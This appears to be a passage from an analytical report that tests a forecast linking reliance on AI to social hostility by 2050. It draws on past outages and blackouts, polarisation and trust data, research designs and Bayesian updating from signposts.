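On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, though most of the affected services came back within six hours. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main competitors recovered sooner. Losses from the same fault varied widely, partly because some companies could restore their systems or work around them faster than others.

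Spain and Portugal lost electricity on 28 April 2025, and most customers had it back by the next morning. The Spanish employers' association CEOE put the cost at about €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of Spain's annual output. These losses came from dependence on the grid, which the claim about 2050 leaves out because that dependence is so old. But a data centre can't run AI without power, so a hospital may lose electricity and AI at the same time.

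The largest AI failure of 2026 came on 3 September, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down within a short time of each other. Walker (2026) notes in *Widespread AI outage underway* that such outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to fail together. Some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Nobody has confirmed a common cause, but SpaceXAI apologised to the "compute partners" that use the centre. The coding tool Cursor also failed because it relied on Claude and Grok (International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*), so a firm that kept it as a backup for Claude would have lost both that morning.

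The 340,000 reports in that headline came from users who told the website Downdetector that ChatGPT wasn't working. They show that many people noticed the outage, but not how much work went undone. Users can also be wrong about what has failed. During a brief fault on 1 December, over 80% of the OpenAI complaints concerned ChatGPT, although the fault affected only pages where customers check their usage (International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*).

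Counts of outages are no better. The International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?* reports that one monitoring service counted more than 100 ChatGPT incidents between mid-August and mid-November, including minor faults. It also mentions an outage of about 10 hours on 11 November. An earlier International Business Times article with the same title reports that another service found 45 OpenAI incidents in the 90 days to late October, with a median length of just under two hours. None of these failures lasted long enough to test the claim about 2050, which requires services to remain crippled after three months.

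### Dislike, trust, isolation and violence

The evidence on hostility is older and more mixed, and some of it measures withdrawal or violence instead:

- **Dislike between parties.** Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2024), in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, compared 12 OECD countries over four decades. Dislike of other parties relative to one's own rose in six and fell in six, including Germany and Sweden. The United States had the largest rise. In 1978 the average American partisan rated their own party 27 points higher than the other on a scale from 0 to 100, and in 2020 the gap was 56 points.
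- **Trust in strangers.** About 34% of Americans said in 2023–24 that most people can be trusted, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in One Another* (2025). That is about the same as in 2018, so the fall since 1972 has levelled off. In Britain the share rose from about 30% around 2000 to 46% in 2022, according to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.
- **Time alone.** Americans spent an average of 285 minutes a day alone in 2003 and 309 in 2019, according to Kannan and Veazie (2023) in *US trends in social isolation, social engagement, and companionship*. The *World Happiness Report 2025* found that about one in four Americans ate all their meals alone on a given day in 2023, 53% more than in 2003.
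- **Political violence.** The US Capitol Police investigated 9,474 threats and other worrying statements or behaviour in 2024 and nearly 15,000 in 2025. German police recorded 84,172 politically motivated crimes in 2024, 40% more than in 2023. Only 4,107 of them were violent, a rise of about 15%.

These measures conflict even within one country. In the United States, supporters of the two main parties dislike each other more and threats against politicians have increased, but trust has been flat since 2018, and murders fell by about 15% in 2024. Survey estimates of support for political violence vary with the wording of the questions. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood and colleagues, 2022) estimates median support at 2.9% after correcting for vague questions and inattentive respondents, compared with 18.5% in earlier estimates.

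Cox (2023), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Make Us Lonelier?*, expects AI to reduce the wish to be around others, partly because an AI companion requires nothing from its user. A weaker wish for company would count as withdrawal. But chatbots can't have caused the rise in time alone between 2003 and 2019, because it came before ChatGPT.

The claim is about people who both distrust most others and feel very cold toward another large group, and none of these figures shows how many people do both. These two sets of people may hardly overlap, so national statistics offices would need to ask the same people both questions by 2028 to provide a baseline.

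### How people behaved when machines stopped

New York lost power in 1965, 1977 and 2003. The 1977 blackout began on a hot July night and lasted about 25 hours. People looted or damaged more than 1,600 shops and started over 1,000 fires, and police arrested nearly 3,800 people. The city stayed mostly calm in 1965 and 2003. Police made about 850 arrests on the night of the 2003 blackout, fewer than on an average day.

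New Yorkers surely relied on electricity at least as much in 2003 as in 1977, so dependence alone can't explain the looting in 1977. The city then had high unemployment and had laid off thousands of police officers after nearly going bankrupt. The 1977 blackout also began after dark, while the 2003 blackout began in the afternoon. With only three cases, nobody can tell how much each of these factors mattered.

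When a machine that a society depends on fails, the failure can do serious harm even if people don't turn on one another. In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) estimate that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York, though the streets stayed calm.

Disaster research generally finds that people help each other in the first days. Rodríguez, Trainor and Quarantelli (2006), in *Rising to the Challenges of a Catastrophe*, found that most behaviour after Hurricane Katrina was helpful, despite news stories of widespread violence. Neighbours formed rescue groups. During the Iberian blackout, people in Madrid gathered around battery radios and volunteers directed traffic.

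An AI failure differs from a hurricane because there is somebody to blame. In *Contamination, Corrosion and the Social Order* (1997), the sociologist William Freudenburg argued that disasters caused by people can produce "corrosive communities", where victims dispute for years who was responsible and who deserves compensation. *Disaster, Litigation, and the Corrosive Community* (Picou, Marshall and Gill, 2004) found this in Cordova, an Alaskan fishing town, where lawsuits over the Exxon Valdez oil spill were a source of lasting stress.

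Help can also run out. Kaniasty and Norris (1993) followed older people in Kentucky before and after serious floods, and found that the victims later felt less supported by others. The blackouts give little reason to expect hostility on the first day of an AI failure, but we can't infer from them how people would behave in the third month, when a supplier and two regional governments might be blaming one another.

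### Why two rising curves prove nothing

A chart with AI use and hostility both rising is weaker evidence for the scenario than it may look, because two rising trends can correlate strongly even when their yearly changes don't move together. Suppose that over five years the share of people using AI goes from 10% to 12%, 20%, 22% and 30%, while hostility goes from 20% to 21%, 22%, 23% and 24%. The correlation is 0.98, but hostility rises by one point every year, whether AI use rises by two points or eight.

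Almost anything that has grown steadily since 2022, including the respondents' ages, would correlate just as well with hostility. Comparing yearly changes helps, but hostility might respond to AI only after several years, so finding no correlation between the changes wouldn't prove that AI is harmless.

Comparing countries is more informative. Computers and the internet spread in all 12 countries that Boxell and colleagues studied, but dislike between parties fell in six of them. Digital technology may still have increased dislike in every country, while something stronger reduced it in those six. A researcher therefore has to find places where dependence on machines differs for reasons unrelated to hostility.

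### Designs that can connect them

The trial of towns with and without fallbacks would be the best test, but governments and companies will create their own comparisons much sooner.

When adoption is staggered, researchers can compare places that change early with places that change later. Suppose one region's hospitals dismiss their reserve staff in 2031 and another's do so in 2036. Between 2030 and 2035, hostility rises by 6 points in the first region, from 20% to 26%, and by 3 points in the second, from 22% to 25%. The estimated effect of losing the fallback is the difference, 3 points. This estimate is right only if hostility would otherwise have risen equally in both regions. Researchers can check whether the regions moved together before 2031, and whether the second region starts to catch up after 2036. They should also ask why the first region cut its staff earlier, because a local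 recession could have caused both the cuts and the hostility.

Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar (2017) used a similar idea in *The Hostile Audience*. Some US states made it easier than others to lay broadband cables, which gave their residents better internet access for reasons that had little to do with how they felt about politics. Better access increased hostility between parties, but only by about 2 percentage points even for a large change in the rules. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) found that political polarisation had grown most among older Americans, who used the internet least, which is hard to reconcile with the internet having a large effect.

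*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) applies a related design to chatbots, comparing changes in web browsing between 2022 and 2024 among households more and less exposed to generative AI. ChatGPT adoption increased leisure browsing but did not significantly change time spent on productivity sites. Researchers could use the same comparison to study how often people see friends or how they feel about other groups. All these studies would measure the effects of use, so researchers would still need to find out how well people managed without the technology.

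Bans cut off access to a machine for longer than most outages do. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers there with programmers in other European countries. In their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Many Italians found ways around the ban in the meantime. According to the summary in *Beyond Code* (2025), their later analysis found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of the work, and less experienced programmers improved.

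The two results cast doubt on the 50% figure, but both suggest that any loss was short-lived. Programmers in 2023 had used ChatGPT for only a few months and could bypass the ban, so a ban in 2035 might hurt much more. A survey of trust during the 2023 ban could have shown whether it also affected relations between people.

Outages provide a cleaner comparison because nobody chooses when they happen. Researchers could compare hospitals whose AI supplier failed with similar hospitals that used another supplier, counting patients treated, complaints, and assaults on staff. Most AI outages are too short for this. Smaller studies can add details that these counts leave out. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), for example, uses diaries to study how knowledge workers experience going without language models.

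Panels that follow the same people can show whether hostility rose before or after they came to rely on AI. Large panels such as Germany's Socio-Economic Panel already include questions about trust. Adding a question such as "If this system stopped for a week, who could do the work?" would cost little. The answers would be most useful when combined with evidence from a ban or an outage, because people in a panel otherwise choose how much to rely on AI.

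### Signposts for 2030, 2035 and 2040

A signpost is an observation, chosen in advance, that would make a scenario more or less likely. Without one, a writer can treat any outcome as confirmation. The thresholds below, for a typical OECD country, follow straight lines from almost no dependence in 2026 and no rise in hostility in 2028 to the levels claimed for 2050.

| Year | Would count toward the scenario | Would count against it |
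|---|---|---|
| 2030 | In drills, hospitals lose at least 7% of their output on the first day without AI, and few hospitals hold such drills. | Most hospitals hold a drill every year and lose less than 2%. |
| 2035 | First-day losses reach 15% in two of the three services, and hostility is up by 5 points. | First-day losses stay below 5%, or hostility is no higher than in 2028 although nearly every organisation uses AI. |
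| 2040 | Losses reach 23% on the first day and 15% after three months. Hostility is up by 8 points, and by 3 points more where fallbacks have gone than where they remain. | Services recover almost fully within three months, or hostility has risen just as much where fallbacks remain. |

Hostility has no signpost for 2030 because the expected rise by then is only about 1 percentage point. If each survey covers 2,000 people and about 20% of them are hostile, the margin of error for the change is about 2.5 percentage points, so a real rise of 1 point would be too small to detect reliably.

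Progress toward the scenario may be uneven. Hospitals could keep their reserve staff until 2038 and then dismiss them all within three years, so a missing sign in 2030 is weaker evidence against the scenario than a missing sign in 2040. An AI outage of more than a week would be informative in any year. If regions shared the remaining capacity and stayed on good terms, that would be evidence against the scenario, while hoarding or attacks on another group would be evidence for it.

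The number of ChatGPT users isn't on the list, because it will probably keep growing on the peaceful paths too.

### Updating the estimate

In the worked estimate, a society with both dependence and hostility had a probability of 20%. Suppose a sign is twice as likely to appear if the world is on course for that outcome, appearing in 60% of the futures that are on course and 30% of those that aren't. Out of 100 possible futures, it would appear in 12 of the 20 that are on course and 24 of the 80 that aren't. Seeing the sign would therefore raise the probability to 12 out of 36, or 33%.

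The general rule uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{on course})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{not on course})}.$$

Here the old odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Doubling them gives 0.5, which is the same as a probability of 33%.

If the forecaster looks for the sign and doesn't find it, the probability should fall. The sign is missing in 8 of the futures that are on course and 56 of the others, so the new probability is 8 out of 64, or 12.5%. A forecaster who raises the estimate when a sign appears but doesn't lower it when the sign is absent will gradually become more confident in the scenario whatever happens.

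The ratio of two is a judgement. A ratio of 1.5 would give 27%, and a ratio of 3 would give 43%. A second sign with a ratio of two would raise 33% to 50%, but only if it adds new information. Two surveys that both find hospitals short of reserve staff are nearly one sign, so counting both in full would exaggerate the evidence.

A sign can also make the joint outcome more likely while making the full claim less likely. Suppose the causal condition holds in a quarter of the dependent and hostile futures, so the full claim starts at 5%. Suppose also that in 2035 researchers find a rise in hostility that lifts the joint outcome to 33%, but hostility has risen just as much in places that kept their fallbacks. If that pattern is a third as likely when the causal condition holds as when it doesn't, the odds of the condition fall from 1:3 to 1:9, a probability of 10%. Assuming the pattern doesn't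 change the estimate of the joint outcome, the probability of the full claim falls to 33% × 10%, or about 3%.
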